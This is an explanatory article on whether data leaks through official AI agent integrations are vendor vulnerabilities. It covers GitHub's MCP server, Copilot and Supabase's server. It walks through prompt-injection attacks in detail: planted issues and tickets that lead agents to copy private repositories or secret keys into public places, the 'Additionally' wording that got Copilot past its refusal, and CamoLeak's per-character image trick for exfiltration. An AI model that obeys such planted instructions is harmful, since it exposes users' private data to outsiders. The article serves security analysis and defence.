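# Data leaks through official AI agent integrations: product vulnerability or inherent agent behavior?

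## How an agent leaks data through an official integration, and what calling it a vulnerability means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It might search a database, read a support ticket or propose a change to a codebase, then choose its next step based on the result. Many software companies now supply an official integration that lets agents read and change data in the company's product. Since 2025, security researchers have shown that agents connected this way to products from GitHub, Supabase, Atlassian, Salesforce and Microsoft can follow instructions that an outsider left in text they read, and send that outsider private data.

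The companies disagreed about what the researchers had found. Some saw no flaw in their own software, some pointed to the customer's settings, and some shipped a fix. The label matters because a company that accepts such a report as a vulnerability normally takes responsibility for fixing the product, while one that rejects it leaves customers to protect themselves.

### The four parties

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. The model reads text and selects which tool to use next. It relies on a client, an application such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, to turn its selections into requests. The client can ask for approval before sending them. Under MCP, the integration is an MCP server, a program that exposes one product's data and actions as a list of tools. The user connects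 these pieces, grants access and sets the task.

The protocol leaves most of the security work to the application. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application enforces consent requirements and keeps the full conversation, while a server receives only the context it needs. So a request to open a private file reaches the server without the conversation that led to it. (The document calls the application the "host" and a connector inside it the "client", a word that ordinarily means the whole application.)

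Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to have proper access controls and recommends that clients show users the inputs of a tool call before sending it. Showing the inputs is meant to prevent exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place where an attacker can read it. Human approval, a step in which the user confirms an agent's action before it happens, is also only recommended. According to the Model Context Protocol's overview, the protocol itself cannot enforce its principles of consent and data protection.

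### A leak, step by step

Suppose a company runs its customer support desk on a product that has an official MCP server. Anyone can file a ticket. An outsider files one that looks like a billing complaint but ends by asking whoever handles it to look up the notes on other customers and paste them into the reply.

Nothing happens until an employee gives the agent an ordinary task, such as dealing with the morning's tickets. The model calls the tool that lists tickets, and the server returns their text, including the outsider's. The model's input now contains both the employee's instructions and the outsider's. If it follows the outsider's, it calls the tool that searches customer notes. The server checks the credentials, which belong to the employee, and returns the notes because the employee is allowed to read them. The model then uses the reply tool to post the notes on the ticket, where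 the outsider reads them.

The employee had permission for every one of these calls. Support staff may read tickets, consult customer notes and answer customers, and the server applied those permissions correctly. The outsider stole no password and broke into no account. In a conventional leak, software gives a record to someone the access rules should have stopped, and an engineer can look for the faulty check and repair it. Here the outsider got the data even though no check failed. Most of the disagreement over classification starts from this, because a vendor (the company that owns the product or integration) can report that the server worked as designed, a finder (the researcher or firm that reports the problem) can report a breach, and both be right.

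An attentive employee could still have stopped the leak at the last call, whose input contained other customers' notes. But according to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which demonstrated a leak of this kind through GitHub's integration, many users don't check, though Claude Desktop asks them to confirm individual tool calls by default. They choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the agent.

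### Why planted text works

The outsider uses indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept before MCP existed, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most work on attacking language models assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that prompts placed where an application would later retrieve them worked against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and against code-completion tools. They also described a possible future attack very similar to the support desk leak, in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it out in another email.

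The underlying problem is that a language model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's ticket as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs the text as a command. Developers can train a model to give its instructions priority, or mark untrusted passages as data, and these measures make attacks harder. But David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries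 prevent SQL injection.

Models also behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent that reads the same ticket twice may leak the notes only once. This makes it harder for a vendor to reproduce a report and for anyone to confirm a fix.

If planted text will sometimes get through, the risk depends on what the agent can do after reading it. The best-known test comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The support agent has all three, through the customer notes, the tickets and the replies. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. External communication is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can put private data in the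 address of an image it loads or a link it gives the user to click.

Willison originally worried that users would assemble the trifecta themselves by combining several MCP servers, a combination no single vendor controls. But an official integration can supply the whole trifecta alone. Willison observed that GitHub's server had all three ingredients in one package (*GitHub MCP Exploited*), and he said the same of the server from Supabase, a database company (*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). When one server has all three, its vendor can less easily blame users for combining servers.

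### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name, "confused deputy," for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's essay from the 1980s, describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

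Hardy asks who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wants output in a particular file has to provide a capability for that file, and so cannot use the compiler's.

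The support agent is this sort of deputy because it acts on a stranger's words with an employee's permissions. It too was harmless until somebody connected it to the customer notes. David C accepts the comparison but argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit the damage it can do. David C praises a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's ticket would then have no access to other customers' notes. It would also be much less useful for some tasks, which may be why vendors do not build integrations this way.

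### How a report travels

The finder of a vulnerability normally tells the vendor before the public. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out the sequence. The finder sends a report to the vendor, or to a third-party coordinator if necessary, and an analyst checks it and ranks it against other reports, which is often called triage. Engineers then prepare a fix, the parties publish an advisory, and customers install the fix. The finder usually keeps the vulnerability secret while the vendor works on it, a period called an embargo. Many vendors also run a bug bounty program, which pays for valid reports.

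In triage, a vendor or bounty program decides whether a report counts as a vulnerability. A rejected report normally earns no bounty and leads to no advisory, although the finder may still publish. A vendor may also pay the finder or quietly change the product without issuing any public record. In joint guidance released in July, NSA (2026), its fellow US agency CISA and partners abroad urged vendors to settle the terms in advance. According to the summary in CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, a vendor's policy should state what proof a report needs and how long the embargo lasts, and should avoid blanket bans on disclosure.

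The public record of a vulnerability, if one exists, is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an identifier that scanners and patching teams use to refer to the same problem. Organizations called CNAs (CVE Numbering Authorities) assign CVEs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the first opportunity to assign one to the CNA whose scope fits best. That is often the vendor, so a company frequently decides whether a problem in its own product gets a CVE.

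The records also use CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), a formula that scores severity from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that severity is not the same as risk. CVE records also refer to CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a catalog of types of software weakness. The catalog includes prompt injection as MITRE's *CWE-1427*, although according to the entry's notes, the root cause of indirect prompt injection may be a different weakness.

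### Three classifications

Rulings on these leaks fall roughly into three classes, and each makes different people responsible for preventing them. First, a vendor may conclude that the server has no flaw. Invariant Labs, which found the GitHub leak, also took this view. It called the leak a critical vulnerability but wrote that the server's code was not at fault, so GitHub could not resolve the problem with server-side patches alone. On this view, prevention falls to whoever controls the rest of the system. Users can grant narrower access, model developers can train models to resist attacks, and client makers can block suspicious sequences of calls or require approval. At least one large client now asks for less approval by default. Willison noted in 2026, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, that Anthropic had made "auto mode", which asks the user to approve far fewer actions, the default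 on several paid plans of its coding client Claude Code.

Attributing a leak to user configuration means that a safer setting existed and the customer was not using it. Supabase's documentation, for instance, recommended a read-only mode, which Willison pointed out prevents the agent from sending data out through the database. The customer then has to change the setting, and the vendor owes little beyond clear instructions. Vendors often call this shared responsibility, though they decide who is responsible for what. The argument is weaker when the unsafe setting was the default, and the CVE rules also treat insecure defaults more severely than changes a user made knowingly.

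When a vendor classifies a leak as a fixable bug, the vendor is responsible for repairing it. An early example is CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025, which affected software from the code-hosting company GitLab. The entry in GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists the affected versions and describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Customers running their own copies had to upgrade, but customers of a hosted service may not have to do anything. A 2026 record carried by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, describes a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon coding service, that could let an outsider use planted content to run commands in a customer's environment. The attack depended on the agent running particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, but Amazon treated it as a bug in its own product, fixed it, and told customers they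 didn't need to take any action.

Fixing a leak may leave the model as easy to mislead as before. Willison listed more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks since April 2023. He found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data left by.

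## GitHub: a leak with no flaw in the server

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be private or public. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug or request a feature, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues, read code and open pull requests with the owner's credentials. An owner who also has private repositories may therefore give the agent all three parts of Willison's trifecta in one step.

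### The pacman demonstration

In May 2025 two researchers at Invariant Labs, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up demonstration repositories to try this. One, called "pacman", was public and contained a simple version of the game Pac-Man. The others were private and held personal projects and sensitive details about the account's supposed owner.

Playing the attacker, Invariant Labs opened an issue on pacman. In it, they praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and suggested fixing this by reading the README file in each of the author's repositories and then adding a chapter about the author. A README introduces a project, so in a private repository it may describe things the owner has told nobody.

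Then, acting as the owner, they used Claude Desktop connected to GitHub's server. They gave Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, a harmless request to look at the repository's open issues. The agent worked through the list until it reached the planted issue, and did what it suggested. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request on pacman containing what it had found. The pull request was public because pacman was, and it contained the name of a private project, Jupiter Star, along with the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

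Invariant Labs published a full trace of the run but no success rate, so the demonstration shows that an ordinary request could lead to the leak, but not how often it would. The company also wrote that the problem affects any agent using GitHub's server, whatever the model. Every such agent is exposed, since it can receive a stranger's text along with access to private code. But this doesn't establish that every model would obey the text, and the experiments covered only Claude Desktop.

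### Could GitHub have fixed it?

Invariant Labs called the leak a critical vulnerability but found no fault in the server's code. These claims are consistent if "vulnerability" refers to the whole arrangement of model, client, server and credentials. But Invariant Labs also wrote of a vulnerability "affecting the GitHub MCP server", which most readers would take to mean that the server was broken. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* was more careful, reporting that the attack used no bug in the server.

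Invariant Labs also claimed that GitHub alone could not resolve the problem with server-side patches, which is harder to accept as stated. The company offered customers of its security product, Guardrails, a sample rule that would have stopped the attack by limiting an agent to one repository per session. If the agent has made a call involving pacman and then tries to open Jupiter Star, Guardrails blocks the second call. It does this by comparing the repository names and owners in successive tool calls. GitHub's server receives the same information, so GitHub could in principle have built the restriction into the server.

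The restriction would have been unpopular, because programmers often need to change a library in one repository and the program that uses it in another, and an agent doing this would have to start again halfway through. It would also not prevent a leak through another company's server connected to the same agent, because those calls don't pass through GitHub's server. So GitHub could have prevented the pacman leak with some inconvenience to its users, but it could not have made the agent less likely to follow planted instructions. Invariant Labs had a commercial reason to look for the solution outside GitHub, though its point about the agent as a whole doesn't depend on that.

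### GitHub's response

GitHub seems never to have replied publicly. Invariant Labs' write-up mentions no response or bounty. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, a later analysis that introduces a logging tool for agents, Arora looked for a response and found none, nor any CVE. According to Arora, a community member filed a reproduction of the attack in August 2025 as issue #844 on the server's repository, where it went stale without an official reply. It is therefore unclear whether GitHub examined the report and rejected it, or regarded it as somebody else's problem from the start.

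In August, GitHub (2025) changed the server to scan for passwords and keys in calls that involve public repositories. It presented the scanning partly as help against prompt injection, which suggests that a vendor may harden a product without admitting a flaw. The scanning would not have caught a salary or a travel plan.

Two measures GitHub (2025) announced that December come closer. The first, on by default, strips hidden material from issues and pull requests before the model receives them: invisible characters, unsafe HTML, and text inside code blocks that a human would not see. GitHub's example is a hidden instruction to list the user's private repositories, so the company evidently had this kind of leak in mind. But an attacker doesn't need to hide anything if the owner doesn't read the issue before the agent does, and the pacman issue was written in plain English.

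The second measure, lockdown mode, also covers visible text. When it is on, the server withholds content in public repositories written by anyone without push access, meaning permission to change the code directly. The stranger who wrote the pacman issue had no such permission. But the owner has to turn the mode on, and the announcement applied it to only seven operations, such as reading an issue or fetching its comments. Listing a repository's issues was not among them, and Invariant Labs expected its payload to take effect as soon as the agent fetched that list. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows describes lockdown more broadly, as making only trusted contributors' issues visible.

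The main reason to leave lockdown mode off is that some jobs need text from everybody. In the same documentation, GitHub lists sorting incoming issues, detecting spam and planning work from users' requests among these jobs, and advises pairing them with other safeguards. An agent asked what strangers have reported needs to read their reports, so lockdown mode is least useful for the kind of request Invariant Labs used in its demonstration.

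A fault in lockdown mode did get a CVE. *CVE-2026-48529 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers versions of the server from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2. When several people shared one server over the web, it kept the first person's credentials and used them to decide which authors to trust for everyone. According to GitHub's advisory, which Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* includes, a wrong decision could let an outsider's injected text reach the model. The advisory rates the fault as medium severity, with a CVSS score of 6, and classifies it as improper access control.

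Using one person's credentials for another person's request is a conventional mistake, and it might have earned a CVE regardless of the consequences. But one of the harms listed in the advisory is that a stranger's text reaches the model, which routinely happens when lockdown mode is off. GitHub could call this a security failure here because it had offered lockdown mode to prevent it, and lockdown mode did not work.

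### What GitHub's rules now exclude

GitHub had no written rule for a case like this when Invariant Labs published. An older copy of GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, from around mid-2025, lists reports that will not earn a bounty. Its entries on GitHub Copilot, the company's AI coding assistant, cover issues such as insecure code suggestions and off-topic chats. Prompt injection and the MCP server don't appear.

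GitHub set out its position in a May 2026 post about its bounty program. It was receiving many more reports, and a growing share of them showed no real harm. The post discusses one common kind of report at length, in which a user encounters something an attacker has prepared, such as a malicious repository or a crafted issue, and is harmed by it. GitHub considered many of these reports accurate but thought they misplaced the security boundary. Under what it calls shared responsibility, users must decide which repositories, issues and code to trust, review content before interacting with it, and look after their own access tokens and settings. If victims have to "actively seek out and engage with" something the attacker controls, GitHub places the boundary at the victim's decision to trust it.

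A table in the post applies this to common cases. GitHub holds users responsible for malicious code in a repository they copied to their own machine, because copying it is "an act of trust". It also holds them responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool, since "the user decided to trust that content." GitHub added that research in these areas was still valuable, and that it wanted to hear about any way to bypass an actual security control that didn't depend on the victim trusting something malicious.

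The current bounty page is more specific about Copilot. GitHub rejects reports showing only that untrusted text can influence the output. A prompt injection report may qualify if it demonstrates a concrete effect, such as bypassing an authorization rule, acting without a required confirmation, or exposing data across repositories or between customers.

GitHub explains on the same page that the MCP server works with the user's own credentials and so "can reach whatever you can reach". It classifies as prompt injection any report that an issue influenced a model or that a client chose a particular tool. To earn a bounty, a researcher has to show the server itself returning data that the user's token should not reach, or performing an action that the token should not permit. The pacman leak does not meet this standard, because the owner's token covered the private repositories and allowed pull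 requests on the public one.

Since July 27, 2026, the public program has paid a fixed $250 for a low-severity finding and $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). Members of an invitation-only group get $30,000 or more for critical findings. Ineligible reports earn nothing. Under the May post, GitHub closes reports in known ineligible categories as "Not Applicable", which can lower a researcher's standing on HackerOne, the platform that handles the reports. The July changes limit how many reports a researcher with low standing can send. Someone who finds another leak like Invariant Labs' now has good reason to publish it without telling GitHub first.

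### The case for the token test

An access token is a credential that determines which GitHub repositories its holder may read or change. The best argument for judging the MCP server by the token is that GitHub can check the token. GitHub doesn't make Claude Desktop or Claude, and its server doesn't see the conversation, so the server cannot determine whether a request to open Jupiter Star reflects the owner's wishes or a stranger's issue. If the server refused the request as suspicious, it would also refuse when the owner wanted the file.

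The test also gives clear results. A researcher can create a token that excludes a certain repository, ask the server for that repository, and see whether any data comes back. GitHub's engineers can reproduce the result, fix the permission check, and confirm the fix. Whether a model follows a planted instruction depends on the model, its version, the wording, and chance. A vendor that paid for every successful injection would be paying for the failures of other companies' models, and could face a new claim for each rewording of the pacman issue.

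The token also gives users a protection that doesn't depend on the model behaving well. A commenter on Hacker News, the programmers' forum, pointed out that GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which an owner can limit to a single repository. With a token for pacman alone, Claude could not have read any private repository, even if it had followed all the instructions in the planted issue. GitHub enforces this limit in its API, the interface through which the server fetches data. In January, GitHub (2026) explained that the server shows every tool to an agent with a fine-grained token, and the API refuses whatever the token doesn't allow.

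This argument strongly supports using the test to find broken access checks, but it is weaker at explaining who should prevent the leak. A narrow token helps an owner whose agent needs only one repository. An owner who wants the same agent to work on public and private code has to grant access to both, and that token lists what the agent may do without regard to order or purpose. It can permit reading Jupiter Star and posting on pacman, but it can't permit both while forbidding the agent to carry text from the first to the second. Invariant Labs similarly complained that tokens' rigid limits often make an agent less useful.

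### Did the owner trust the stranger?

GitHub's stated reason for excluding prompt injection doesn't fit the pacman case well. The owner asked an agent to look at the open issues in their own repository. They hadn't chosen or read the stranger's issue, so they had no view on whether it was honest. People read issues partly to decide which ones to take seriously, so any decision to trust one comes after reading it.

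A person who copies a malicious repository and runs it chose that repository from more than 600 million, could have inspected it, and knows that running a program means carrying out its author's instructions. "Actively seek out and engage with" is a fair description of what that person did. In the pacman case, by contrast, the attacker approached the owner through a channel that GitHub provides so that strangers can write to project owners. Reading a stranger's message is normally safe, even when the message is hostile. It became dangerous here because the reader was an agent with access to private files, and an owner could easily miss that this changes the risk.

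However, in its bounty rules for Copilot's coding agent, which works on issues that people assign to it, GitHub calls what the agent reads "untrusted input". Lockdown mode also treats an issue as untrusted if its author lacks push access, as a stranger would. Both are hard to reconcile with the claim that a user trusts an issue by asking an agent to read it.

GitHub has a better argument for excluding the leak from its bounty program than the grounds in its table. Another item on its own list makes users responsible for their tokens, and the owner of pacman gave an agent a token that gave access to every private repository. That was a real choice, unlike the supposed decision to trust an unread issue. Whether it is fair to hold users responsible for this configuration choice depends on how well they understand the danger and how much trouble the safer token causes them.

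### Two rules for one kind of leak

The Copilot rules and the MCP paragraph are on the same page, but they seem to give opposite answers on whether a report of the pacman attack is eligible. Under the general Copilot rule, a prompt injection report may be eligible if it demonstrates data exposure across repositories, and the attack put data from private repositories in a public one. Under the MCP paragraph, the report is ineligible unless the server exceeded the token's permissions, which it did not. The MCP paragraph also describes such reports as prompt injection already covered on the page, which refers the reader back to the general rule.

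One way to reconcile them is to distinguish GitHub's own agent from agents built by others. GitHub builds Copilot and decides what it can reach. The coding agent, for example, works in an environment that GitHub confines to a single repository. If it reached into another repository, as Claude did, it would cross a boundary GitHub had set, and a researcher who made it do so would have an eligible report. With Claude Desktop, GitHub supplied only the server, and the only boundary it had set was the token. On this reading, "cross-repository exposure" means bypassing a restriction between repositories, and the token that the owner of pacman gave Claude had no such restriction.

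This explains most of the page, but GitHub does not state it, and it is harder to apply when GitHub supplies both the agent and the server. In July 2026 the security company Noma Security described such a case in Levi's *GitLost*, which reported that a crafted issue in an organization's public repository could extract data from its private ones through GitHub Agentic Workflows. This feature runs an AI agent, which can be Copilot or Claude, on tasks that a team writes in ordinary language.

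Noma tested the attack on its own repositories. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the planted issue looked like a follow-up from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. Assigning the issue to somebody started the workflow, and Copilot then fetched the README of a private repository and posted it as a public comment. Copilot refused the instruction until the researchers put the word "Additionally" in front of it, apparently because the model then treated it as part of the current task. An agent in GitHub's own product could still make much the same mistake more than a year after the pacman demonstration.

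Expert Insights called the workflow misconfigured because it could read other repositories and comment in public, against GitHub's advice to grant as few permissions as possible. GitHub appears to have taken a similar view, though it didn't say so. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* confirms that Noma reported the problem to GitHub. When the news came out, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated the documentation to describe the risky configuration, but had issued no CVE, advisory or public statement.

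On a plain reading of the Copilot rules, GitLost might have qualified. A prompt injection in a GitHub product exposed data across repositories, and the report demonstrated this. If GitHub instead treats the team's broad permissions as the deciding factor, then in practice it also applies the MCP test to its own agents whenever a customer sets the permissions. It would help people who find vulnerabilities if GitHub stated on the bounty page which interpretation applies.

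### CamoLeak

GitHub had already treated one leak of this kind as a fault in its own product. In June 2025, the month after Invariant Labs' publication, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a way to steal private code through Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives this method a CVSS severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

The planted text was in a hidden comment, which GitHub allows in pull request descriptions. When another user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, Copilot read the hidden comment too. Copilot has the same permissions as the person asking, so instructions in the comment could lead it to that person's private repositories. Mayraz first had Copilot encode what it found and add it to the end of a link. This worked, but only if the victim clicked the link.

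An image would need no click, because browsers fetch images automatically. GitHub had anticipated this, and its site tells browsers to load images only from GitHub's own domains. Images from elsewhere go through a proxy called Camo. GitHub replaces each outside address with a Camo address that carries a cryptographic signature, and Camo ignores any address without a valid one. Copilot could not forge signatures, so it could not create a valid new address containing stolen text.

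GitHub's API signs the image addresses in any text a user submits, so Mayraz submitted one address for each letter and symbol in advance and put the signed addresses in the hidden comment. In the same comment, Mayraz asked Copilot to play a game by drawing the private text as a row of images, one per character. The victim's browser requested the images in order, and Camo passed each request to Mayraz's server, which returned a transparent dot. The text could then be reconstructed from the order of the requests. A random number at the end of each address kept Camo from answering with a stored copy. Mayraz used this method to extract the description of an unpatched security flaw from an issue in a private project. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that the attack also obtained keys for Amazon's cloud service.

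GitHub's older list of ineligible reports included Camo. GitHub did not consider it a security risk that people could use the proxy to send requests to outside servers, which they could do in many other ways. That was reasonable while a human author fixed the images on a page beforehand, but not once an assistant could choose them based on what it had just read in a private repository.

Mayraz reported the problem through HackerOne, and GitHub told Legit Security that the problem was fixed as of August 14. The fix stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. This closed the silent route, but would not by itself prevent Copilot from obeying a hidden comment or producing the kind of link Mayraz tried first.

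Legit Security's account mentions neither a bounty nor a CVE. Some news sites do give a CVE number. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*, for instance, wrongly identifies CamoLeak as CVE-2025-59145. The official record, MITRE's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), assigns that number to malicious code in an unrelated JavaScript package. A security team that used the number to check its exposure to CamoLeak would look for the wrong software.

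CamoLeak would not have passed the test that GitHub now applies to its MCP server. Copilot read only what the victim was allowed to read, just as Claude did in the pacman case. But Mayraz had defeated a control meant to stop data from leaving through images, so GitHub had something specific to repair. GitHub owned both the chat window that displayed the images and the site where the pacman data left in a pull request. Copilot Chat can do without images, but an agent that cannot open pull requests on public repositories is of little use to their maintainers.

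## Supabase: the risk of connecting an agent to production data

Supabase hosts Postgres databases for app developers. Postgres is an open-source database system that takes commands in SQL. In April 2025 the company released an official MCP server, which lets an agent list a project's tables, run SQL and deploy code. The agent can run any SQL it writes, so it can read or change any table that its database account can. GitHub's server instead gives an agent specific operations, such as fetching an issue.

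In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, showed how a stranger could exploit this in a mock customer support system. According to Tansive, an open-source project that built a defense against the attack, the system had one table for tickets, one for their messages, and one called integration_tokens, which held secret API keys. The attacker posted a message in a ticket telling Cursor's agent to read integration_tokens and post its full contents as a new message in the ticket. When a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent read the planted message, queried the secret table and inserted the keys into the thread, where the attacker could read them.

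Other hosting companies had similar problems. According to *MCP vulnerability catalog* (sammorrowdrums, 2026), the security firm Tramlines showed that planted text could make an agent hand a Heroku app over to an attacker, and described a comparable exploit of Neon's official server in a Hacker News comment.

### From guardrails to "never"

That July, a Supabase engineer with the username gregnr replied to General Analysis on Hacker News, saying it had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered Supabase's messages. If so, the report never went through ordinary triage, and Supabase's position has to be inferred from its public statements. In the main ones, Supabase mentions neither a CVE nor a bounty.

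gregnr wrote that Supabase had begun recommending read-only mode in its documentation a few weeks earlier. It had also started wrapping query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them, and had written tests to confirm that weaker models resisted the attack. After this the published attacks "stopped working", and even Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, followed the injected instructions much less often. But gregnr called these measures mitigations, said prompt injection was generally unsolved, and thought any database with private data was still at risk.

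Both statements can be true, because Supabase had shown only that its changes defeated particular wordings, and an attacker can try a new wording by filing another ticket. The wrapper is also only text in the model's input, so the model may still follow the planted message instead. gregnr gave no success rates from before or after the change.

Another commenter, tptacek, compared the wrapper to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript and then running it with full trust, and said that approach had never worked. tptacek would have one model context read the tickets and another run SQL, with ordinary code checking what passes between them. Cursor has only one context. On this view, Supabase could not make Cursor safe by rewording query results, and the mistake was connecting Cursor at all to a production database (one that a live app uses, with real customers' data).

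By September Supabase largely agreed with this. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledges its author's initial urge to object to General Analysis's setup, which no security team would have approved. But many Supabase customers have no security team. They are "vibe coders", people who build software by telling an AI what they want, often alone, and they develop directly on the production database because they never made a separate one for testing. The article says Supabase is responsible for helping them do this as safely as possible.

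In the post, Supabase denied that the leak was a vulnerability specific to MCP and called it "a property of how LLMs interact with tools." Under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", it admitted that the wrapper and some experimental classifiers had reduced the risk without eliminating it. Supabase now advised customers never to connect agents directly to production data, and to use a development database or anonymized records instead. It suggested that companies running their own model consider CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

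Supabase was right that the agent followed the instructions in the ticket because of how language models work. But Supabase's server let the agent read every table and write to a thread that the attacker could see, and Supabase could have limited that access without solving prompt injection.

Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. That is somewhat reassuring, but a customer might not notice a leak, since the queries would come from an authorized account during ordinary work.

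The same post corrected General Analysis by noting that Supabase had never hosted an MCP server. Developers ran its open-source program themselves or through third parties. Seventeen days after the post, on October 3, Supabase (2025) launched a hosted server that any client could reach at a single web address. When customers run the program themselves, a safer version protects them only if they install it. Supabase can change a hosted server for all its users at once, so it now has more power to prevent such leaks than it had when General Analysis published.

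### Did the agent bypass row-level security?

Row-level security is a Postgres feature that controls which rows of a table each user may see. For example, a developer might write a policy that lets customers read only the tickets they filed. When a customer queries the table, the database leaves out everyone else's tickets. Many Supabase apps depend on such policies to keep customers from seeing each other's data.

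General Analysis stressed that Cursor had used an account called service_role, which "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections" (quoted by Willison). Supabase replied in its September post that MCP does not bypass these protections, which "remain fully enforced". It then added that an MCP server may operate at a higher privilege, as this one had.

The two accounts describe the same event. Postgres applies the policies to some accounts and exempts others, including service_role. SailPoint's *Supabase Service Role JWT*, a reference page on the credential for this account, says it gives unrestricted access to all tables. When Cursor queried integration_tokens, the database followed its rules and returned every row. Supabase is right that nobody defeated the mechanism, but it gave no protection, as General Analysis says. "Fully enforced" would therefore mislead a customer who had written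 careful policies and assumed that they also applied to the agent.

So row-level security had no fault to repair, and blame depends on who chose an account exempt from it. With GitHub, the owner creates a token and decides which repositories it covers, but Supabase users had less control. Supabase's May 2026 documentation listed settings for read-only access, limiting the agent to one project, and removing groups of tools, but none made the server run queries with a customer's permissions. The user decided to connect the agent, but its high privileges came mostly from Supabase's design.

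The design was sensible for Supabase's intended use. An agent that creates tables and writes security policies needs administrator permissions, which the developer already has in Supabase's dashboard. Supabase also warns in its documentation that the server acts with the developer's permissions and that developers shouldn't give their customers access to it.

Row-level security roughly adds authorization to arbitrary SQL, for accounts that are subject to it, though one commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that this is hard to do and that Supabase did not seem to have tried. Supabase has since listed a second MCP server, based on PostgREST, which turns a Postgres database into a web API. In September 2025 it said it planned for such a server to use a customer's existing row-level policies. If the agent had read each ticket with only the permissions of the customer who wrote it, much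 as Willison and Bista's rule would require, it could not have retrieved the keys in response to the planted message, provided that the developer had protected the table. But an agent with such limited permissions would be useless for administering the database.

Supabase has also narrowed the main server's privileges for some customers. Until August 2026, only the owner of an organization could authorize the connection to Claude. Then Supabase (2026) introduced a system that an administrator authorizes once. Each employee's agent runs with that employee's existing role, so it can do no more than the employee could. These limits wouldn't have stopped General Analysis's attack if the developer was allowed to read integration_tokens. The system also requires business plans from both Supabase and Anthropic, plus the identity service Okta, so it is of little use to the solo builders that Supabase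 worried about in 2025.

### What read-only mode prevents

In read-only mode, the server runs every query through a Postgres account that cannot write, so the database rejects a write even if an attacker has persuaded the model to attempt it. According to Supabase, the mode also disables other tools that make changes, such as those that deploy code or create projects. Read-only mode would have stopped General Analysis's attack at its last step, because Cursor could not have inserted the keys into the ticket.

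In read-only mode, Cursor would still read the planted message and could still query the secret table. The keys would then be in the model's input and could leak through any other tool the client offers, such as a second MCP server that sends email. Supabase acknowledged this in its September post, calling prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

The protection the mode gives therefore depends on what else the user has connected. It protects very well if the client has no other way to send data out, but if the client has web access and several other servers, it blocks only one of many ways. The mode also does not narrow what the agent can read. Without a project setting, an agent can reach all of the user's projects, including ones unrelated to the task.

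Developers lose a lot if the agent can't create tables, because Supabase promotes the server as a way to build apps, and an agent can't build much of an app without that ability.

### Who is responsible for an unsafe default?

The user has to turn on read-only mode. In its July 2026 GitHub instructions, Supabase describes the setting as "Recommended by default", but the sample configuration there contains only the server's address. A user who copies it gets an agent that can write to the database and access every project.

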